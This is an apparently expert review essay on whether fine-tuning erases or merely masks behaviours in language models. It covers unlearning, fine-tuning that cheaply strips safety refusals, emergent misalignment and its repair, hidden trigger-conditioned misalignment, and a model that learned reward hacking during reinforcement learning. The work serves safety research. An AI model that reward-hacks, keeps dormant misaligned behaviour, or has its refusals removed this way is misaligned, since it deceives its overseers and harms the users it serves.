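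Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that a learned behavior's influence can eventually fade, but slowly. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that omitted some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own output, but still interpreted them correctly in text they read. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training, as random variation in the updates gradually moved the weights. The time to stop using a rule grew in proportion to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to lose its internal representation in proportion to 1/η². Stopping fine-tuning when the bad outputs disappear would therefore be far too early to erase the behavior this way.

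### Getting close to the control, and what it costs

If the old weights cause the head start, one remedy is to discard them. In Lee and colleagues' Unlearn-and-Distill method, a developer first suppresses the behavior with ordinary unlearning, then trains a randomly initialized network to imitate the suppressed model, a process called distillation. The new network learns from the suppressed model's outputs and has no direct access to abilities that remain in its weights. In some of the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the new network relearned almost as slowly as the control.

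The result depends on how good the suppressed model is. In the arithmetic experiment, suppression with RMU left 62% accuracy on the operations to keep and 6.8% on those to forget. Training the model toward maximum uncertainty on the forget set left 80% and 1.3%, and the copy distilled from that model also resisted relearning better.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partially and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, replaces the suppressed weights θ with

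(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to give up and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took longer. At its strongest settings, UNDO matched the control's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining on filtered data would need. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires someone to judge all of it.

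That is still most of the compute needed to train a new model. Lee and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive version on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and a repair that used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but reduced general knowledge by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. They had no comparison version of Gemma that had never learned the hazardous knowledge. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related method that repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones.

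For small image classifiers, partially damaging the weights can take much less compute. Siddiqui and colleagues added random noise to every weight and then fine-tuned on the retain set for one epoch, compared with 300 epochs for the original training. After retain-only retraining, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was 61%, not far above the control's accuracy of about 50%. When they instead fine-tuned for one epoch with weight decay but no added noise, it was almost 100%. The noise lowered general accuracy somewhat, to 90.1% after retraining, compared with 93.7% without it. On Imagenette, which has larger images, the gap from the control was wider, with 78.9% accuracy compared with the control's 63.5%.

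Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that unlearning resists retraining better when it moves the weights farther from their original values. Chen and colleagues argue that distance isn't enough. They added noise to Qwen2.5-14B until its weights had moved almost as far as under FRP, but its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. They argue that a robust edit must change the weights that matter most for the forget set and preserve those that matter for everything else.

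FRP applies this idea by setting such weights to zero. In the TOFU experiment, it zeroed about 3% of the weights in the MLP layers. It needs no gradient training and came closer to the control than NPO or RMU did. But it scored only 0.405 for general usefulness, against the control's 0.593, and its savings were still substantial at 0.45. Chen and colleagues mention low-rank editing as a possible extension but did not test it.

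The successful procedures all change the weights in more directions than a typical adapter does. Distillation into a new network replaces every weight, and UNDO and added noise disturb the weights in all directions. This gives some reason to doubt that adapters can remove the head start for something as widespread as a language, though much less for a behavior that a small adapter planted.

### Low-rank fixes measured against a control

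The largest comparison involving a low-rank fix is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models serve as controls because they approximate models that never learned this material. The low-rank fix was circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters at six layers to preserve the model's internal activity on harmless text and make its activity on hazardous text perpendicular to the original.

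Circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well on ordinary tests. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as the models with post-training fixes. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' answers about biological threats. The Wikipedia result is stronger evidence of masking than the biology result, because the Wikipedia articles were not chosen to teach the missing knowledge.

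The comparison has two weaknesses. Each retraining result is an average of two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs, so it does not show whether the rank of the retraining mattered. The filter was also deliberately broad. Its stricter version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, including harmless biology, so the filtered models may have relearned more slowly than a model that lacked only the hazardous facts would have.

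Another test showed that circuit breaking can also impair a model more than never learning the facts would. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could read it and answer correctly, but filtered models with added circuit breakers often could not. The adapter had made the models process the subject badly, which may be useful for safety.

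Filtering adds little compute for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. The classifier that checked suspicious documents used 0.83% as much compute as the training. For a model that already exists, filtering requires a new training run, in this case on 550 billion tokens. UNDO would still require compute equivalent to training on about 330 billion tokens if its best ratio held at this scale, which nobody has shown.

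Two smaller experiments used low-rank fixes and closer controls. Yoon and colleagues trained a model to unlearn invented authors, and Fu and Gao edited a backdoored adapter. At best, both came close to the control, but in both cases the behavior had come from fine-tuning. Circuit breaking fell far short on knowledge from the original training. None of these experiments compared low-rank and full versions of the same fix against one control, so we cannot tell from them how much of the shortfall is due to rank.

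Dispositions are harder to compare in this way. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special knowledge. A model that never saw reckless advice might therefore become reckless almost as fast as one that had been reckless before. Savings would then be low even if the fix had only masked the habit, and a relearning test would have little power to distinguish masking from erasure.

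## Experiments that undo safety training

Developers usually finish training a chat model by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The model may then decline to explain how to write malware, although its original training data included a good deal about malware. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that low-rank fine-tuning can remove such refusals cheaply.

If a small update makes the model answer again, the safety training had only masked the ability, provided that the update did not teach the answers. Harmless training data make that easy to rule out. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that ordinary fine-tuning data also weaken safety, though less than harmful examples do. After one pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst possible harmfulness score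 to 31.8% of 330 harmful requests. Alpaca doesn't teach anyone to write malware, so the model must have had that ability all along. (GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained through OpenAI's service, but the main experiments on Llama 2 used full fine-tuning and gave a similar result.)

### What happens to the refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 refusals and then on Alpaca. The table shows how often the model fulfilled harmful requests and how it scored on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing earns 25%. Whether the second update erased the refusals or masked them in turn is a separate question.

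| Training on Alpaca | Harmful requests fulfilled | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63.1% |
| LoRA (rank 32), 100 examples | 11.0% | 65.3% |
| LoRA (rank 32), 5,000 examples | 31.2% | 63.2% |
| Full, 100 examples | 59.6% | 47.2% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 67.6% | 27.6% |

LoRA weakened the refusals much less than full fine-tuning did, but full fine-tuning at these settings damaged the whole model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rank itself. The comparison is cleaner for Qwen2.5-7B. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by only five points but raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from zero to 67.5%. LoRA raised that share to 2.5%.

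The refusals were also easy to bring back. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the rate of harmful responses to 0%, and after training on 5,000 it took 50. This suggests that the refusals were only masked, and measurements inside the model also found a surviving refusal signal. But the experiment didn't include a model without any safety training, so we don't know how many examples it would take to teach one to refuse.

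Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" also helped, without any training. Guo and colleagues argue that the phrase adds no safety knowledge, so that knowledge must have survived. A model without safety training might also follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal, because people do. However, the phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on 256. That difference is some evidence that part of the safety training survived.

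### LoX and the safety subspace

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tried to locate refusal behavior in the weights. They trained Llama-2-7B for safety on up to 65,600 preference examples and subtracted the old weights from the new to get an alignment update, ΔW_align, for each matrix. They split each update into rank-one pieces, ordered by singular value. The "safety subspace" is the span of the output directions of the k largest pieces. These directions form the columns of U_k, so multiplying an update by U_kU_kᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace.

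Adding only the six largest pieces per matrix to the original weights produced a model that refused about as reliably as the fully aligned one. For three other aligned models, three pieces were enough. A very low-rank change can therefore be enough to suppress a wide range of harmful answers.

To measure what later fine-tuning does to the subspace, Perin and colleagues used

R = ‖U_kU_kᵀM‖ / ‖M‖,

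where M is the total change from the original weights, so M = ΔW_align before fine-tuning and ΔW_align + ΔW_ft after it. R is the share of the change, by norm, that lies in the safety subspace. With k = 10, fine-tuning on school math problems lowered R from 0.387 to 0.218 in the model aligned on 65,600 examples, and from 0.431 to 0.170 in one aligned on 22,500. The second model also lost more of its safety. (How much more is unclear, because the paper gives its rate of harmful answers as 33%, 47% and 53% in different places.)

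They take the fall in R as evidence that fine-tuning counteracts the safety directions. But R also falls if fine-tuning leaves those directions alone and makes a large change elsewhere. Suppose the alignment update has norm 10 and its component in the subspace has norm 4, so R is 0.4. If fine-tuning adds an update of norm 15 that is perpendicular to both the alignment update and the subspace, the total norm rises to √(100 + 225), or about 18. R drops to 4/18 = 0.22, although the component in the subspace hasn't changed.

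The published figures look much like this. The last column below gives the values expected if fine-tuning had added a purely random update, 1.5 times as large as the alignment update, to matrices with 4,096 rows.

| k | R before fine-tuning | R after, measured | R after a random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.362 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.533 |
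| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.790 |

The measured values are averages over all the matrices, so they could hide some cancellation. Still, they are not evidence that fine-tuning removed the safety update. Fine-tuning may only have outweighed the update, which would explain why refusals return so easily.

LoX itself is a defense that strengthens the largest pieces before anyone else fine-tunes the model:

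W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αU_kU_kᵀΔW_align.

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six largest pieces count 2.25 times as much as before. The method needs no training. It lowered the rate of harmful answers after every kind of fine-tuning in the main experiment:

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 52% | 7% |
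| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The last row averages three runs, which with LoX came out at 12%, 38% and 77%. LoX also did less for models with weaker safety training. In the model aligned on 22,500 examples, it lowered the rate after Alpaca only from 69% to 56%, and the obedience examples did more damage with LoX than without it. (The paper lists no adapter settings for the alignment or the fine-tuning, so both were presumably full updates.)

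LoX strengthens the refusals that mask the harmful knowledge but doesn't remove any of that knowledge. It also lowered the best-aligned model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, before any further fine-tuning.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, offer a likely reason for this trade-off. They trained aligned models on math or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each new update that lay along the main directions of the alignment update. These directions preserved more of both the math gain and the harm than random directions that kept equally large parts of the update. Any change along them seems to have a large effect, so "safety subspace" is a misleading name.

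### Sharp curvature and the fourth-power law

None of this explains why fine-tuning on math should disturb refusals, since an unrelated update should miss them if they depend on only a few directions among billions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the update does miss those directions at first but then turns toward them.

They describe sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the weights move a little in a given direction. A direction is sharply curved if a small step along it changes the outputs a lot. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g the matrix of its derivatives. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by

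−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms of order t³.

Even if the gradient g has no component along the sensitive directions, (∇g)g may have one, because the gradient changes as the weights move. The drift along those directions then grows as t², and the damage to safety grows as the square of the drift, which is t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a model could look stable for a while and then fail quickly.

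The law rests on three conditions:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions, all of them sharply curved.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is nearly perpendicular to them.
- The gradient turns toward them with at least a certain strength, γ.

The derivation also assumes that the model starts out optimal for the safety skill (a weaker assumption is enough) and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. It applies only to early training.

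The proof has a gap. The lower bound on the damage is a t⁴ term minus an error of order t³, and for small t the error is larger. If both have a coefficient of 1, then at t = 0.01 the error is a hundred times larger and the bound is negative. The fourth-power law may still be true, but the proof as printed does not establish it.

The experiments do not test it either, because Springer and colleagues measured harmfulness only at the end of training. They also did not measure γ, which would take too much computation. They found that safety was sensitive to only a few directions. The overlap between an update and those directions mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones under full fine-tuning, but not under rank-64 LoRA. LoRA training did not always damage safety: training on math left Llama-3.2-3B at 1.10 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before, but the same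 data raised Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63.

Guo and colleagues agree about the small number of directions but not about the sharpness. In their measurements, safety training reduced the curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers, and harmless fine-tuning then raised it again in the last few. Their measure depends on the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain to refuse. The low curvature may therefore show little more than that safety training worked.

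### Do models spring back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation based on the amount of data. It calls this elasticity, meaning that after a disturbance, a model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining.

Their theorem applies to a model trained on a large pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set and a little new data. As the new data grow, the model's fit to the alignment set worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining set, by a factor proportional to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining set is a million times larger, the fit to the alignment set worsens a million times as fast, up to a constant factor. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise attributes the fragility of alignment to this imbalance in size. But the theorem assumes that the model learns from all three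 sets together. Developers train on them in sequence, and the theorem doesn't cover the effect of order.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they interpreted as resistance to alignment. But some differences were tiny (0.1719 versus 0.1721), and the loss may have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

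The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the experiment with positive movie reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but their performance fell faster in the second stage and ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The paper does not specify whether any of these updates were low-rank.

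### Is all fine-tuning shallow?

The evidence from safety training doesn't show that fine-tuning can only mask what a model learned earlier. Refusal training suppresses abilities that the model built up over a vast pretraining corpus. An engineer correcting a model that learned to give reckless medical advice from a few thousand bad examples has to overcome only the effect of those examples, because both pretraining and the original safety training favor sensible advice. If models do tend to return to earlier behavior, that tendency would help the correction.

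Ji and colleagues tested a version of this case with the movie reviews. They trained models on negative text first and positive text second, and the models again rebounded. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the good training coming first, and any modest round of fine-tuning seems easy to reverse, including a harmful one.

But Ji and colleagues scored only what the models wrote and ran no relearning test, so the second round of training may have masked what the models learned in the first rather than erased it.

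The asymmetry also depends on the behavior being trained. Pretraining data contains plenty of reckless advice, but nothing to support an invented author's birthday or a malicious command tied to a nonsense trigger. Fine-tuning on bad examples may therefore have uncovered a tendency the model already had, much as fine-tuning on Alpaca uncovered harmful answers, and a correction would cover it again. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably protect models from harmful fine-tuning, which also suggests this explanation.

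Some things learned in fine-tuning are less fragile than refusals. Many of the planted backdoors described earlier survived clean training almost intact. Guo and colleagues also taught their models science questions and news articles, then trained them on the same 100 Alpaca examples, again with full updates. In three of the four cases, either the first step taught the model little or nothing, or the second left it worse than it began. The exception was Qwen on the news articles. Its score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 and then fell to 37.9, so it kept about four-fifths of its gain, while the same examples removed most of the refusals in the Qwen model trained for safety. One case is weak evidence, but it gives the engineer a reason not to rely on unrelated training to remove a bad habit.

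## Experiments that retrain misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless medical advice. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and suggest crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in that experiment, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security course, so it apparently depended on the intent behind the code.

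A very small update can cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) built "model organisms" of it, which are models misaligned on purpose for study. They trained their published models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues produced the misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix. Models with 14 billion parameters gave up to 40% misaligned answers while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. On a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a rank-one adapter has 10,240 trainable parameters, less than a millionth of the number in a 14-billion-parameter model.

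So little is enough probably because the model already has most of what it needs. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on misaligned data amplifies internal features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and deception. The leading explanation is that models acquire such "personas" in pretraining. Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B can't confirm this, because they used the released model, which had already been through instruction tuning, but they show that a persona is present before any fine-tuning for misalignment. When Nadaf extracted the persona from that model and added it to the same model's activations, up to 45.4% of the answers became misaligned, compared with 27.7% for a model fine-tuned to be misaligned. Deleting a misaligned adapter therefore leaves a model that still has the persona. The deletion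 still counts as erasure, because the control model, which never learned the misaligned behavior, has the persona too.

Fine-tuning at a higher rank can make a model more misaligned. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained adapters for Gemma3-4B, a model that takes images as well as text, on 1,500 examples of racial stereotyping about photographs of faces. When they then asked the model about unrelated pictures, its misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 39 after training at rank 8 and 71 at rank 256, compared with 1.4 before training. Every run used the same learning rate and one pass through the data, so the larger adapters may simply have learned faster.

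### Repair with a few good examples

In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. They trained a GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained it on secure code in batches of four examples. Misalignment fell to 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. Retraining on correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment after 35 steps.

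The model retrained on secure code ended up less likely to return to its original habit of writing insecure code than the model retrained on good health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original domain may reverse more of the bad training, while good data from another domain may mainly suppress its spread to other subjects. On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviors became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues also caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

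Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, ran a similar repair with low-rank updates throughout. They prepared good and bad answers for 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing), and trained a misaligned model on the bad answers for each combination. To repair a model, they merged the adapter from that training into the base weights, then trained a new rank-32 adapter on good answers from one combination. Most repairs brought misalignment on 240 broader prompts close to zero, whichever task the bad answers had covered.

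After the merge, the misaligned behavior was part of the frozen weights, so the new adapter had to cancel it or outweigh it. Near-zero scores could result from either. The prompts covered all four tasks, which made the test somewhat harder than one using unrelated questions, because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads most strongly to prompts that share the task of the bad data. But a small remainder would still be easy to miss, since if 0.4% of answers were misaligned, a set of 240 would contain about one.

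Gulati and Raval had less success with their image model. They gave the rank-128 version another round of low-rank training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain, and its misalignment score fell only from 70.7 to 40.8. Their scoring method may account for part of the remaining score, because it keeps the worst of three answers to each question. Even so, ordinary prompts were enough to show that the retraining had not removed all of the misalignment.

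### Testing the repair in a code format

The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on 10,000 good chats, described earlier, passed when tested with ordinary prompts. But when a system prompt asked for Python strings, 0.41% of its answers to the eight standard questions were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

These percentages represent very few misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, or 2,400 in all. A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers, compared with about one on the standard questions. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the factor of ten is a rough estimate. The misalignment was concentrated in two of the questions. If all ten answers came from those two, their average rate was about 1.6%.

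Separate runs used only 100 or 1,000 good chats. Misalignment fell as the number of chats increased, with or without the code format, but none of the three amounts eliminated it under the code format. The effect did not depend on the exact wording of the system prompt, since misalignment also rose when the question was embedded in a web application template or came with a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1 and when the good chats came from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions used in the safety experiments.

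The rank of the updates to GPT-4o is unknown, both here and in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Better evidence about low-rank updates comes from Dubiński and colleagues' replication on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. They used LoRA for both stages, probably at rank 32, as in their other DeepSeek experiments. They repaired the model with up to about 43,000 good chats, but the code format still elicited misaligned answers. A low-rank repair can therefore leave some misalignment in place, but without a matching run of full fine-tuning, we cannot tell whether the low rank contributed.

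### Retraining compared with mixing

Developers may also try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing good data with the bad in a single training run. Under the code format, this worked much worse than the two-stage repair. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% good chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, more than 50 times the rate after the repair, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. On the standard questions, both models looked almost as good as the repaired one, with misalignment below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 across all mixtures with up to 90% insecure code.

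What each procedure rewards can explain the difference. In a mixed run, both insecure code and good chats lower the loss throughout training, so the model does best by learning both and distinguishing their contexts, which is more like planting a backdoor than removing one. In the two-stage repair, the second stage does not reward insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a mixture in which an ordinary subject, fish, separated the harmful examples from the safe ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for a road trip.

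The 0.41% that remained after the two-stage repair shows that the repair did not fully erase the behavior, since GPT-4o without any fine-tuning scored 0% under the same prompt. A model trained on secure code and then on the same 10,000 chats would have been a closer control. The repaired model had learned from the good chats to behave well in conversation, but it kept a trace of the old behavior in the setting where it had learned to behave badly.

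But the repair did far more than hide the problem from standard questions. A model trained on 90% insecure code gave 25.0% misaligned answers in the code format, which is a reasonable stand-in for the rate before the repair. Relative to that rate, training on 10,000 chats eliminated about 98% of the misaligned answers in a format the chats were not designed to cover. I would call the repair mostly successful, though some misalignment remained. Output rates cannot establish how much of the underlying mechanism is left. Testing whether a few examples of insecure code bring the misalignment back, with a suitable control, would give a better idea.

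### When the repair retrains the bad adapter

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested what happens when a repaired model is trained on bad data again. They took Turner and colleagues' risky financial advice and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of the 6,000 questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B in three rounds, on bad advice, good advice and bad advice again. The base weights stayed frozen. Some runs used a single rank-one adapter with α = 256, and others used rank-32 adapters with α = 64 on all the target matrices. With the usual scaling factor α/r, the rank-one correction is multiplied by 256 and the rank-32 correction by 2, so the rank-one update does not necessarily have a small effect, even though it has few parameters.

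Misalignment rose quickly in the first round of training and dropped within 40 examples in the second. In the third round it did not return, as if the good advice had made the model immune. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the third round misaligned the model again.

The effect of equal answer lengths on the speed of the repair is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappears, but the results section still describes repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment and its repair are both brittle. Nadaf concludes more narrowly that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment itself. Nadaf also points out that the uneven lengths were in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues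 had generated, so this flaw does not undermine the earlier studies that used other data.

A model that had never seen bad advice would also become misaligned after a round of it, so the loss of immunity doesn't show that the good advice had only masked the misalignment. Retraining could have erased the behavior completely here, because the misalignment was in the adapter and the second round trained that same adapter. Its matrices A and B could have moved to values they could have reached without the bad advice.

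A rank-one adapter has little capacity to mask a learned behavior. It has only one input direction and one output direction, so it cannot keep the bad correction and add a good one. Retraining has to shrink, turn or reverse the existing correction. It might still turn the correction so that it responds mainly to prompts that resemble the bad data, which would leave the model conditionally misaligned. A rank-32 adapter can keep the old correction and add another that outweighs it. Comparing the two ranks could therefore show whether spare rank makes masking more likely.

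Telling erasure from masking requires measuring the savings in relearning, which is how much faster a model relearns a behavior than a model that never had it learns it. Rao and colleagues nearly had the right control for this. They trained some models on bad, good and then bad advice, and others on good, bad and then good advice. The second group first trained on bad advice in the second round, after training on good advice. That round can serve as the never-learned control for the first group's last round, as long as the answer lengths and training settings match.

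If the repaired model relapsed much sooner than this control first became misaligned, that would be good evidence of masking. If both took about equally long, the test would have found no trace of the earlier misalignment. Rao and colleagues do not report this comparison. They tracked how the adapter's direction changed from step to step, but it can change many times without returning to where it started.

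Misalignment spiked soon after the first bad round began, which makes relapse speeds hard to compare. If the control relapses almost at once, a repaired model could not relapse much faster. A lower learning rate and more frequent tests would help. The researchers should also ask questions that resemble the financial training data, since two models could relapse equally fast on general questions but at different speeds on those.

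Nadaf tested for a misaligned disposition without retraining, by adding the persona to a model's internal activity in increasing doses and recording the dose at which misalignment began. If a repair has removed the disposition, the model should need a larger dose than it did before the repair. A model that Nadaf had repaired by editing its weights needed the same dose as the unedited model, so the edit had not removed the disposition. For a retrained adapter, the natural comparison would be with the base model, because a complete repair should raise the dose to the base model's level.

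### Misalignment learned by cheating

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose bad examples and trained the model to imitate them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, instead studied a model that learned to reward hack on its own during reinforcement learning, earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading rather than doing the task. It then became misaligned more broadly. The researchers gave it safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

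According to Dubiński and colleagues, this safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests. On some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. That is the worst result among several tests, but it is a much larger residue than the ten answers from GPT-4o. It also matters more in practice, because carrying out tasks is a normal use of such a model and requires no unusual prompt. Nothing they report links the result to low-rank updates. The more likely cause is that the safety training covered conversations but not agentic tasks.

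An engineer who knows what the bad data looked like can imitate it when testing a repair, but the right cue may still be easy to overlook. Betley and colleagues had used the security-course version of their data as a harmless control, and for GPT-4.1 it appeared harmless on the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues later put the same questions in a classroom framing like that of the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

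Some cues would be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler, using data with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never said they were Hitler when asked their name in the format of the training data. But some did so at substantial rates when a system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

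## Measurements inside fine-tuned models

When a prompt that would reveal a behavior is hard to guess, researchers who have the weights can look inside the model for what remains of the behavior. They have several methods, and each can give misleading results.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict information, such as whether a story contains a plot twist, from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. For instance, after the deleting update in the two-by-two example, a probe on the next layer could still detect the trigger because of the skip connection.

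A probe can fail even when the information is still present. Suppose two internal features can each be 1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they match. No linear probe can get all four combinations right, but a later layer could multiply the features and recover the answer.

Pruning removes parts of the network. If deleting a few neurons brings back an old skill, the network must have kept most of that skill, because deleting neurons can hardly teach it. If the skill doesn't return, it may be gone, or too many neurons may be suppressing it.

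Researchers can also compare the model before and after fine-tuning by measuring how similar its activations are on the same inputs or by computing the singular values of the weight change. These comparisons show how much the model changed and in what pattern, but not whether the unwanted behavior was part of what changed.

### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) combined probes, pruning and retraining to study small models whose skills they had chosen. They used ordinary continued training throughout, without adapters.

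One model, a transformer with about 3 million parameters, learned several tasks on strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter occurred. In the most skewed version of the pretraining data, the letter to count was "a" 99.9% of the time. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count "b". In some runs, every training string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. After this training, it did well on strings that followed the pattern and badly on others.

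Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small transformation on top of an old skill that makes the skill seem to have disappeared. When they had fine-tuned a model at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count "a"s and made it worse at the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of "a"s from the model's internal activity. They also made models by using a tool called Tracr to convert a counting program directly into transformer weights. After they fine-tuned these models on strings with the same kind of pattern, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy on the old task by more than 60 percentage points.

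They also retrained the letter-counting models to count "a" again. The control model, which had learned to count only "b" before the same training, reached perfect accuracy after 4,500 steps, and only at the higher of two learning rates. The fine-tuned models needed about 3,000 steps in the slowest case, about a third fewer. Fine-tuned models that had seen many "b" examples in pretraining did well again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models trained more harshly, to give wrong answers when asked to count "a", recovered about as quickly.

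Whether the model showed the old skill could also depend on the prompt. In one experiment, the counting task had three names, two of which appeared in pretraining only with the letter "a". The researchers fine-tuned the model to count "b" under the third name, after which it failed to count "a" under that name. With enough earlier training on "b", it still counted "a" perfectly under the other two names, a pattern that resembles conditional misalignment.

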